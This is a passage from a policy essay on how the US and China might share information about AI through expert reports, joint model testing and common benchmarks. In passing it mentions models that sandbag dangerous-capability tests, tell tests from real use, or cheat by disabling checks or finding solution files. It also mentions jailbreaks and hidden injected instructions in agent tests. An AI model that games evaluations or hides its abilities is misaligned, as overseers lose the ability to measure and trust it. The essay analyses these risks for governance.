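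These ratings come from one scholar, and most of the missions dealt with local disputes or elections, so the ratings are a loose guide to rivalry between great powers, but they still suggest where AI might fit. The United States and China are very uncertain about each other's AI, so an institution could provide useful information, but both have strong intelligence services and are suspicious of each other. Lindley expected that transparency could help peacekeeping missions in a similar position, but that it would be difficult.

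### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI developer can withhold its best model from testers, much as Iraq hid its enrichment work from the inspectors who measured its declared fuel. If states had to report only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, developers could stay just below the limit, as Russia and Belarus did under the Vienna Document with 12,700 troops.

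Nuclear accounting works poorly for AI models because software is so easy to copy. Taking uranium from a declared store leaves less of it there, but a company can copy a model's parameters to another data centre without removing the original, so finding every declared item in place does not rule out a second copy. The chips that run large models are easier to count, and big data centres are hard to hide from satellites, but neither chip counts nor satellite images show what the chips are computing.

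AI also differs from these earlier cases because private companies hold most of the facts, so a government may file a false report in good faith. The closest precedent is the official who cannot make a laboratory answer the questions on the biological weapons forms. The armies in the Vienna Document and the secret programmes in Iraq and the Soviet Union, by contrast, belonged to the governments that reported on them, and those governments knew the truth and chose what to say. Private ownership does help outsiders in one way, because company employees can resign, join competitors and talk to journalists far more easily than Pasechnik could leave the Soviet Union.

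Annual declarations would also be slow. Biological weapons reports are due on 15 April and cover the previous calendar year, so some of the activities in them took place more than 15 months earlier. That delay matters little for a list of vaccine factories, but an AI developer may release several new models in that time. Members last revised the reporting forms in 2011, and only slightly, and transparency was still on the agenda when they met in August 2026 (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026).

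## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are expected to declare their laboratories every year, but no treaty requires states to do the same for their AI systems. The widest channels for information about AI are two shared assessments, which are scientific reports by experts whom several states nominated or appointed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in its second edition in February, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report on 1 July. China took part in both. The United States declined to back the February report and voted against appointing the UN panel's members.

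Both groups of experts review existing research and do not carry out inspections, so governments should not expect their reports to reveal a rival's secrets. Institutionalists argue more modestly that if scientists from rival states publicly agree on what AI can do, their governments have one less thing to dispute.

### Who writes the Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* originated at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where world leaders asked for an evidence base on general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, chairs it. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, run the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

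More than 30 people write the text, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. The full draft then goes to an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior scientists, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decide which comments to accept. Nominees give only technical feedback, so a government can point out mistakes but cannot remove sentences it dislikes. Under the ground rules in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the writers must explain where and why experts disagree, and may note dissenting views. Nominees also have the task of promoting the findings in their own countries, according to the British government's notice on the panel, *International AI Safety Report*.

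The 2026 report lists China among the nominating countries but not the United States, although the 2025 edition named the US Department of Commerce. Bengio confirmed that the United States commented on earlier drafts of the 2026 report but declined to sign the final version. The department did not respond to a journalist's question about the decision. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January, so its refusal may reflect a general retreat from international bodies more than disagreement with the text.

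The American government's refusal to sign the report removed few American contributors. The writers include researchers at Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the draft. The report had a Chinese government nominee, and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing were senior advisers, but none of the 18 companies that reviewed the draft was Chinese. Because companies hold most of the facts about frontier models, the absence of Chinese companies probably deprives readers of more information than the absence of the American government.

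### The vote on the UN panel

The UN panel has a broader mandate and a more political origin. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, recounts that an advisory body to the Secretary-General spent nearly a year studying international discussions of AI and concluded that they lacked a scientific basis. The General Assembly created the panel in 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Secretary-General then chose 40 names from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*). No country could have more than two members. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government.

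The Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, whom it accused of close links with state institutions, including a large state-owned bank.

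The American delegate objected that the panel and a new forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) also quotes her as saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

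This complaint fits the Dialogue, where governments discuss policy, better than it fits the panel, which is not allowed to recommend policy. Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) reported that Bengio, who also co-chairs the panel, said at the report's launch that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. The American delegate also could not have disputed any of the panel's findings, since its members had not yet met. The United States had also let the Assembly adopt the panel's terms of reference by consensus the year before.

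Keohane's point that schemes attract those with the most to gain suggests another reason for reluctance. The Secretary-General promised that the panel would let all states discuss AI "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. That offer is much less attractive to the country in the lead than to most of the 193 member states.

The two Chinese members are Song Haitao, who heads an AI institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, a cloud computing specialist at the Chinese Academy of Engineering (Li, 2026, *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists*). The two Americans are Vipin Kumar, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer. The American presence is larger than the limit of two per country suggests, because some members from other countries work in the United States. Aleksandra Korolova, for example, is from Latvia but teaches at Princeton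 (United Nations, *Panel Members*).

### How forty people agreed

The members first met in March and had about three months to write the report. They divided into seven working groups, met for three days in Madrid in April and held more than 60 online meetings. Each member could refuse to approve the final text and the report would record the refusal, but no member could veto what the majority supported. Bengio told the General Assembly on 19 June that nobody had refused, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The other chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, warned that delegates should read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because agreement among 40 people pulls a text towards the centre.

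Rivals could make good use of such a baseline if they knew which panel members accepted it. But the published text represents a "broad consensus", and the panel does not expect any member to endorse every point. American and Chinese officials therefore cannot tell whether the two members from the other country accept a particular sentence.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) made this one of their main criticisms in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published on the website Tech Policy Press a week after the report. They argued that the panel had smoothed away disagreement, although its mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. The panel published no method for weighing evidence or choosing topics and no declarations of members' interests. It named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but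 did not disclose the sums or conditions. The critics did not allege that anyone had captured the panel, and Dignum had served on the body that recommended creating it.

The chairs had addressed some of these points in June, before the criticism appeared. Ressa said that members disclose conflicts of interest continually, that confidentiality rules apply, and that few outsiders can see documents or attend meetings. These may be good safeguards, but outsiders have to take them on trust. In February, Britain had urged the members to publish their operating procedures. In June it asked whether they would publish their method, and neither chair answered at the meeting.

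The panel also faces the opposite of the American complaint. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* faults it for describing the concentration of computing power without recommending reforms to redistribute control. The panel's mandate rules out such recommendations. China's delegate, a supporter of the panel, also hoped in June for "practical, effective, and actionable" recommendations, which the panel cannot provide.

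### Where the figures come from

The UN report compares the United States and China on several measures, including computing power. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. The panel's source is *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a workshop paper by Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim.

The panel did not always include the important qualifier "known". In the executive summary, the 75% refers to "the world's top 500 AI supercomputers". A later caption presents it as roughly the American share of global AI computing capacity, a much larger claim. If China had built a huge cluster in secret, the statement about known supercomputers would still be true, but the other two could be false. Such a dataset is most likely to miss the clusters that a rival most wants to know about.

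The panel also cites Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, which found that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and all others 13. By this measure the United States leads by less than two to one, whereas in known computing power it leads by five to one. A reader of the panel's report could therefore conclude either that the race is close or that it isn't, which matters because close races can be the dangerous ones in models of AI races. Neither comparison shows how good the best models are or which ones developers are holding back.

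The most detailed evidence on capability is about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Most of it comes from two accounts that Anthropic published on 7 April 2026. In May, engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provided a useful outside check by reporting that they had fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with the usual 20 to 30 a month. Anthropic's accounts had been public for twelve weeks when the panel summarised them, so readers in Beijing could already have seen them.

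The panel's report has nothing comparable for China. The only Chinese models it names are Alibaba's Qwen series and DeepSeek's V3 and R1, in a short history of open-source AI that relies on the developers' own papers. R1 was released in January 2025, about 18 months before the report appeared. An American official who wanted to know what China's best models could do in the summer of 2026 would have learned almost nothing from it.

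Tucker and colleagues objected that the panel warns against developers' assessments of their own products and then relies on them. The panel's evidence on Mythos and the Chinese models largely supports this objection. The objection is weaker for computing power and the number of models, where outside researchers produced the figures, and for the length of tasks AI agents can complete, which the non-profit evaluator METR measures.

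The panel attributes none of these comparisons to unpublished government data. Its mandate is to synthesise existing research, and the Safety Report is a synthesis too. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues also added new scenarios and forecasts, drawing on research by the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but these were not disclosures by states. A nominee could let private knowledge guide a comment on a draft. UK AISI, whose staff help to run the secretariat, also tests models for the British government. But readers cannot detect such an influence, so a rival could hardly rely on it.

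The two assessments also depend on each other. Besides Bengio, two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. Ressa told the General Assembly that the panel had relied on the Safety Report's synthesis of AI's impacts and risks. A government should therefore not count agreement between the two as two independent confirmations.

### What the experts cannot see

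The UN panel acknowledged how much it relies on developers. Companies know their systems from the inside and largely design the safety tests, while government experts mainly receive the results companies choose to share. Citing the Safety Report, the panel concluded that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

Even honestly reported results are becoming harder to interpret. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training. Many models now score almost perfectly on older tests, so those tests can no longer separate a very capable model from an even better one. Bengio and colleagues found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

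The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adds that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, whether or not people had instructed it to. The panel treats this as a safety problem, but it also matters for relations between rival states. A state could hide an ability by training its best model to fail the test before handing it over, instead of withholding the model.

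The panel formally lists seven evidence gaps: productivity, jobs, the use of biology and chemistry by malicious non-state groups, the environment, the supply chain, the effectiveness of governance, and the effects of AI on individuals and societies. The list omits the question that most troubles the US and Chinese governments, which is what the other country's unreleased AI systems can do.

Military AI is missing for a different reason. Resolution 79/325 confines the panel to the "non-military domain", and Russia's delegate insisted on that limit in June. Bengio told delegates that the report would still discuss cyberattacks, since criminals and terrorists could launch them too. The panel can therefore describe a model that breaks into computer networks, but it cannot examine whether an army uses one. It covers the capabilities that developers have made public and some company conduct, but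 not states' military conduct.

Annual reports on AI also go out of date quickly. According to a study that the panel cites, the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow three- to eightfold between annual editions. For this reason, the Safety Report's team published two interim updates between the first and second editions.

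### Common knowledge without new information

These reports tell the two rivals almost nothing new about capabilities. Both governments can read the same company announcements and research papers, and both have intelligence services that look for the rest. But uncertainty can also fall when a fact becomes common knowledge, meaning that both sides know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on.

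Suppose American and Chinese officials are discussing a rule that would require developers to test models before release. Experts on both sides know that some models can recognise when they are being tested. If either delegation brings this up, the other may suspect an excuse for avoiding tests. If both governments had already accepted a report that describes the problem, either side could raise it with less risk of seeming evasive, so the report would make the talks easier even though it taught nobody anything new about AI.

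This benefit depends on acceptance, so the American refusals harm it more than they harm the content of the reports. Chinese officials know that Washington saw drafts of the Safety Report and then declined to sign, without a public explanation. They cannot tell whether Washington disputes the findings or merely dislikes international reports. China's own acceptance is fairly weak. It voted for the UN panel before the members had written anything, and both reports state that they do not represent the views of governments.

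At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line, which Tucker and colleagues call its sharpest independence problem. But this procedure also makes it awkward for a government to deny later what it has approved. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a compromise to encourage political support, in which an advisory council could amend the report's language and approve the final text by a two-thirds majority. The UN instead gave the scientists full discretion. Oweke, who negotiated over AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel has to balance independence, expertise and political legitimacy. If the aim is common knowledge between rivals, the panel is probably too independent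 of governments, although a text that Washington and Beijing had to approve line by line might contain very little.

A shared vocabulary requires less commitment. The UN panel distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also publish some of what others would need to reproduce them. Negotiators who confused the two could sign a rule that each side understood differently. Definitions can also mislead. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* argues that the panel obscures who makes AI models by writing as if they came from nowhere. In a dispute between states, a government told only that "an AI agent" attacked its network would still have to find out who built the agent and who started it.

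The third possible benefit is contact between experts. Most members of the UN panel attended two or three meetings a week, and Ressa said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part. Keohane valued such familiarity among officials, but the panel's members are not officials, and the rules that protect their independence also stop them from speaking for anyone in power. A Chinese engineer's opinion of an American benchmark is little evidence of what Beijing intends. The Safety Report's nominees are closer to governments, and some, such as Canada's chief science adviser, hold office, but the United States no longer has a nominee in that group.

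Both reports at least reach their readers. Fudan University in Shanghai published a commentary on the UN report, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), within five days. The 193 member states had the report when they met to discuss AI at the Global Dialogue in Geneva. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes that meeting as one of several summits that, as its title suggests, did not bring the two countries closer.

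States without frontier developers gain the most. The United Nations promotes the panel as a way to level "the information playing field". In June, Morocco's delegate complained that governments had so far learned about AI from the companies that make it, and Uganda's delegate complained that developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced systems. A free and reasonably impartial summary gives these states new information. It could also matter indirectly to the two rivals, since other governments may one day have to judge the rivals' claims about each other.

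The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). Before then it plans shorter briefs, and has mentioned the environment, child safety, governance instruments, space, quantum technology, the law and financial markets as possible topics. The European Union also asked for briefs on recent developments in AI and on cybersecurity, which would come closer to what the rivals want to know about each other.

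## Joint model testing and the search for common measures

The UN panel and the Safety Report summarise tests that others have run. Since November 2024, a group of governments has tested AI models together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Its officials can read what the Network publishes but have no say in which models it tests or how.

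The members ran three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, mainly to learn how to test models. Rival states would face the same problem. If two laboratories get different scores for the same model, a state that compares its own score with a rival's may see a lead that does not exist.

### What the members tested

In October and November 2024, government testers in the United States, Britain and Singapore ran Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta lets anyone download. They used public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the Singaporean team at first got 89.9% and the American team 96.4%. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams then shared their code and the model's answers to find out why. Their programs had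 extracted the model's final answer differently and let it write different amounts of working. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, almost the same as the American one, while Britain's was 94.8%.

The next exercise, in February 2025, examined whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. Australia repeated the tests in Mandarin, and Japan repeated them in Japanese. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as violent crime, privacy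 and piracy, and their own reviewers checked the answers. The reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but the members did not publish which model received which score. The models did worst on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its rules.

In July 2025 the members moved on to testing agents, AI systems that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. An agent passed if, for example, it refused to find a fake passport, or ignored a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The larger of two models passed about 46% of the tasks and the smaller about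 23%. Agents could also fail by refusing a harmless request or using their tools badly, so the pass rates reflect competence as well as safety.

UK AISI led the other half of the exercise, in which Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave hacking puzzles to two open models. In each puzzle, the agent has to find a hidden string of text, for example by breaking a code. At one common setting, the stronger model scored 67.5% on Intercode, a set of 79 puzzles, but only 10.5% on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level puzzles. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results.

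The United States founded the Network but is not on the list of participants for either 2025 exercise. It contributed indirectly, because the participants used a version of Cybench written by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body.

Nothing in these reports suggests that any government examined a rival's unreleased model. Anyone could download Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Seah and colleagues do not name the models from July 2025, so readers cannot tell whether any was Chinese. However, three of the four main models were open, and the developer of the fourth had described its language abilities, which suggests that it had already been released.

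The members' hacking tests came closest to measuring a dangerous capability. Korea AISI also lists the hacking benchmark Cybench among the benchmarks for February 2025. But the puzzles were public, and in July 2025 both models failed the harder set about nine times out of ten. Models such as Claude Mythos Preview have since found flaws in real software. The tests on fraud and violent crime mostly measured whether a model would help, not how much harm its help could do. No exercise covered biological or chemical weapons.

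### Why one model gets different scores

Suppose an American laboratory gives a model 100 hacking tasks, with one attempt at each, and the model passes 40. If the tasks are a random sample of all tasks of that kind, the standard error of the score is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

If a model passes 40 of 100 tasks, the 95% range for its true pass rate is roughly 30% to 50%. A Chinese laboratory that drew another 100 tasks of the same kind could easily get 48% from the same model. Using 400 tasks would shrink the margin from about 10 points to about 5, at four times the cost.

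The score also depends on how many attempts the laboratory allows. Testers often count a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds, a measure they call pass@k, where *k* is the number of attempts. Three models that all average 40 passes on a single attempt can then look very different:

| How the model gets its 40 passes | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
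| It always solves the same 40 tasks and never the others | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| It always solves 20, solves another 40 half the time, and never solves the rest | 40 | 50 | 59 | 60 |
| It has a 40% chance on every task | 40 | 64 | 92 | 99 |

In the middle row, for example, a second attempt raises the chance of solving each of the 40 uncertain tasks from a half to three-quarters, which adds 10 expected passes.

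Real models can be this inconsistent. In the July 2025 exercise, the models attempted each task ten times. One model had mixed results on 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles, solving them on some attempts and failing on others, and the other had mixed results on 39. A laboratory that reported the best of ten attempts would publish a much higher figure than one that reported the average from the same records. Both figures are valid, but the best of ten is more relevant to a hacker who can keep trying and needs only one success, while the average is more relevant to a company that wants to rely on an agent.

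Extra attempts do less to reduce the margin of error. For the model in the middle row, averaging five attempts at each task cuts the margin from 9.6 points to 7.8, and ten attempts cut it only to 7.6, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Seah and colleagues similarly found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort that a tester puts into drawing out a model's full ability. In November 2024, the three teams gave Llama a reading test called SQuAD2.0, which includes questions that the text does not answer. The British team gave basic instructions and scored 73.3%. The American team wrote detailed instructions, told the model to reason step by step, and scored 82.7%. Both teams reported margins of less than half a point, so chance does not explain the gap. A government testing a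 rival's model may well get a lower score than the developer would, since the developer has had months to learn what works.

Too much adjustment causes the opposite error. A tester who keeps rewriting the instructions until the model does well on a set of tasks will overstate how it would do on new ones. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for independent testers, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggest using 70 to 80% of the tasks for adjustments and the rest for the final score, a rule of thumb that can be relaxed for larger sets. With a set of 100 tasks, holding back 25 makes the final score imprecise, since a score of 40% would have a margin of error of 19 points.

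Testing models at identical settings may still favour one of them. Temperature, for example, controls how random a model's choice of words is. When testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while the other's barely changed. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a shorter account of the same tests, attributes the fall to the wrong model, an easy mistake because the models are identified by letters.

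Tests of agents add another source of difference, because scores also depend on the agent's tools and computing environment. In July 2025, testers removed the tool for running Python programs. Both models found ways around this, but on Intercode one used 13 times as much text as before and the other 120 times as much, so a tight limit on text could have turned successes into failures. The set-up also had faults. In one puzzle, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. A laboratory that had repaired the puzzles first would probably have got higher scores.

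Translation can change what a task measures. In the language exercise, Canadian testers prepared prompts in Cantonese, including one on copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. They judged the answers by Canadian law, under which the poem had been out of copyright since 2016, so helping to copy it was legal. Translation is even harder when testing agents. Testers have to decide whether to translate the names of tools and files, and if they change a name in the task but not in the tool, the agent may not work.

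Human graders are slow, so laboratories often use a second AI model as a judge to grade the answers. Seah and colleagues compared two such judges with human graders. On average, one judge disagreed with the humans about whether an agent had passed in about 23% of cases, and the other in about 28%. In one task an agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, which the human graders considered malicious and the judges considered harmless. The judges were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin, which could distort a comparison between American and Chinese tests. People also disagree with one another, for instance over whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor.

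Two honest laboratories could therefore report 40% and 60% for the same model. If each were testing its own country's best model, the same gap would look like a clear lead.

### What the members agreed in 2026

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement, prepared at a meeting in San Diego two months earlier. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, testers should decide what to measure before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and match their elicitation to their purpose. They should read records of what the model did, describe each test separately, state how uncertain the results are, and write the main findings clearly enough for non-specialists to follow. They should also consider different languages and cultures. Most of this is ordinary good science, but it addresses the failings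 that the joint exercises had exposed.

The members did not settle whether every test needs a theory of how the ability it measures could cause harm, what testers should do first when money is short, how much they should publish, how flexible a standard report form should be, or how to test a complete product and not just the model inside it. Of these questions, how much to publish matters most for rivals. Canada's institute has since argued for openness about aims and methods, but would withhold test questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

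The guide for independent testers followed in July 2026, when the members met in Seoul. Its most useful idea for comparing models is to separate how a model produces its answers from how testers grade them. Graders should apply the same standard to every model. But testers who want to know the most each model can do may have to give each one different instructions, because a prompt that suits one model may reveal little about another. This advice is sensible among allies, but it creates a problem between rivals, since each could suspect the other of working harder on its own model.

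The International Network's guide also leaves out much of what rivals would want to measure. It covers automated tests of ability, but excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. It does not explain how to interpret results. Much of its advice applies to agents, but it refers readers elsewhere for the added difficulties of testing them. The Network's members plan to address agents next.

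The change of name in December 2025 had already signalled narrower aims. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that Britain would coordinate the Network and that members would focus on the science of measurement. The American and British institutes had earlier dropped "safety" from their own names. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the change as a shift from a narrower interest in AI safety institutions to comparable measurement.

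NIST, the US standards agency, states in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that its CAISI takes part in the network to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The phrase does not name China, but officials in Beijing would easily infer that it refers to China. It also suggests that Washington sees testing standards as something to compete over. A technical body that avoids arguments about safety might otherwise seem easier for China to join or work with.

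### Chinese tests and Chinese terms

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within China's industry ministry, launched a safety benchmark in April 2024. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes the results CAICT published in July 2025 for 15 models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". Most of the results in its later research report are anonymous. Risk grades are hard to compare with a pass rate because laboratories may define medium and high risk differently. An American tester would need CAICT's tasks, scores and cut-off points to convert the grades into pass rates.

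The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, chose subjects closer to those of Western testers. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025, covers dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. It sets "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. An American company could easily understand these categories, but a model that stays below a Chinese red line might still exceed the company's own limit, because the two may rest on different tests or on different choices about attempts, tools and grading. The laboratory and CAICT also helped to found the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in exchanges with foreign institutes, according to Tsinghua University.

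Differences in language add to the difficulty. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, and ChinAI's translator writes "safety/security" throughout. CAICT's categories under this heading range from coding models to smartphones. Its tests have also covered "public order and morality", and in a joint test with Ant Group it found sensitive content in 6% of the reasoning of DeepSeek's model R1. An American official who read that a Chinese model had failed a safety test might think of hacking or biological weapons, when the model had actually written something that Chinese censors dislike. English terms also vary. The Network's guide uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks and notes that others call this a benchmark and reserve "evaluation" for the whole activity.

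More Chinese test results may be coming. In May 2026 China's national computer emergency team announced an initiative to test AI for cybersecurity (Digital Policy Alert, *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity*, 2026). On 29 June the State Council, China's cabinet, called for better rules on testing and certification. Trivium China took this as a sign that Beijing was preparing to control the release of models (*State Council signals AI safety testing regime*, 2026). If so, Chinese testers would have strong reasons to design tests for their own regulators, whether or not foreigners could compare the results.

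### Offers of a common standard

Chinese institutions have also invited foreigners to share tests. In July 2026, at a UN technology summit in Geneva, CAICT launched the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems. CAICT asked organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and their capacity to run them, Brookings reported. The following week in Shanghai, the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) released an international version of its QiuSuo benchmarks, which cover computing power, language models, agents and robots. SESEC's *International Forum on AI Standardization Convened at WAIC 2026 in Shanghai* (2026) lists Huawei and Baidu among the co-publishers of the international version and "international mutual recognition of evaluation results" among its aims.

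Mutual recognition means that one country accepts test results from another country's laboratories. Many countries do this for electrical goods such as kettles, because they agree on how to measure leakage current. AI testing doesn't yet have such agreed measures. In November 2024, three friendly governments needed to share code and records to agree on how well one model did school maths. American and Chinese laboratories would have to share at least as much with each other. Sharing records of a school maths test would be fairly harmless, but records of a hacking test may contain working attacks and would show the other side how the testers got a model to perform at its best. Huawei and Baidu also make AI models, so foreign governments would want to know how much influence these companies had over the test tasks.

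Older standards bodies are more neutral venues. In December 2025, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency to which both countries belong, approved a recommendation on assessing foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. The ITU published it the following March, according to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* (2026). The recommendation, *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025), specifies the overall workflow of an assessment and the dimensions to assess, as described in its summary. Two laboratories could follow the same workflow and still choose different tasks, numbers of attempts and graders.

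The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partner for electrical standards, the IEC, also have a widely used AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001. It covers how an organisation manages AI and does not measure what a model can do. CESI has built a scheme for rating companies on it, so Chinese and Western organisations already share some vocabulary. But neither this standard nor the ITU's general framework would make American and Chinese hacking scores comparable.

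For now, the safest way to compare models from both countries is for one laboratory to test them in the same way. CAISI has done this with Chinese models that anyone can download. The method cannot be used on models that a developer keeps to itself, and the other country may reject the laboratory's choices about how to test.

### A common test without shared scores

The United States and China could agree on a test even if neither would show the other its results. Each could then measure its own models and the rival's public ones on a scale that both accept. If they later negotiated a limit on hacking ability, they would already have a way to define that limit. A common scale would also help in an emergency. A warning that an escaped agent "can solve 60% of advanced hacking tasks" means little unless both governments know which tasks were used, and how many attempts and what tools the agent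 had. Keohane expected regimes to provide common standards of this kind.

Agreeing on a test would leave each side's private information private, so a government that fears a secret Chinese or American breakthrough would have just as much reason to fear it. But agreeing in advance would take little effort, and it would avoid a long technical argument when the two sides had a result to exchange.

A serious objection is that developers can game a test once they know what is in it. A company that wants to look advanced can train its model on the questions, while one facing a limit on dangerous abilities would aim for a low score. Models may also cheat without anyone telling them to. The Network's guide warns of models that search for the answers online, disable the checks on their work or find solution files that testers have left accessible.

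Keeping test questions secret prevents models from memorising the answers, but it weakens the case for a common test. If American officials wrote the questions and kept them secret, Chinese officials could not run the test or judge whether it was fair. If both sides had the questions, either could pass them to its own developers. A full set of questions and answers on biological weapons or hacking might also help an attacker, which is why Canada's institute would withhold them.

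As a compromise, each side could write its own secret tasks from a common description and test them on the same open-weight model. Suppose this reference model passed 40 of 100 American tasks and 55 of 100 Chinese ones. Both sides could publish those figures and conclude that the Chinese set was probably easier, although a 15-point gap is barely larger than chance would explain with so few tasks. They would need several reference models, since some tasks distinguish well between weak models but poorly between strong ones. The Network's work on Llama in November 2024 shows that laboratories in different countries can do this kind of calibration when they share enough detail. Calibration would not reveal whether a developer that wanted a low score had withheld its best model, because it measures only how hard the tasks are.

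## Company reports under the G7 and Seoul pledges

A developer knows what its best model can do and how its own staff handle it, even if it keeps the model from every outside tester. Governments have therefore asked developers to report on themselves. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, set up a questionnaire for this purpose, and companies made separate pledges at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. States sponsor both schemes, but companies supply the information and publish it online, so the Chinese government can read an American company's report as soon as the US government can.

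### The Hiroshima questionnaire

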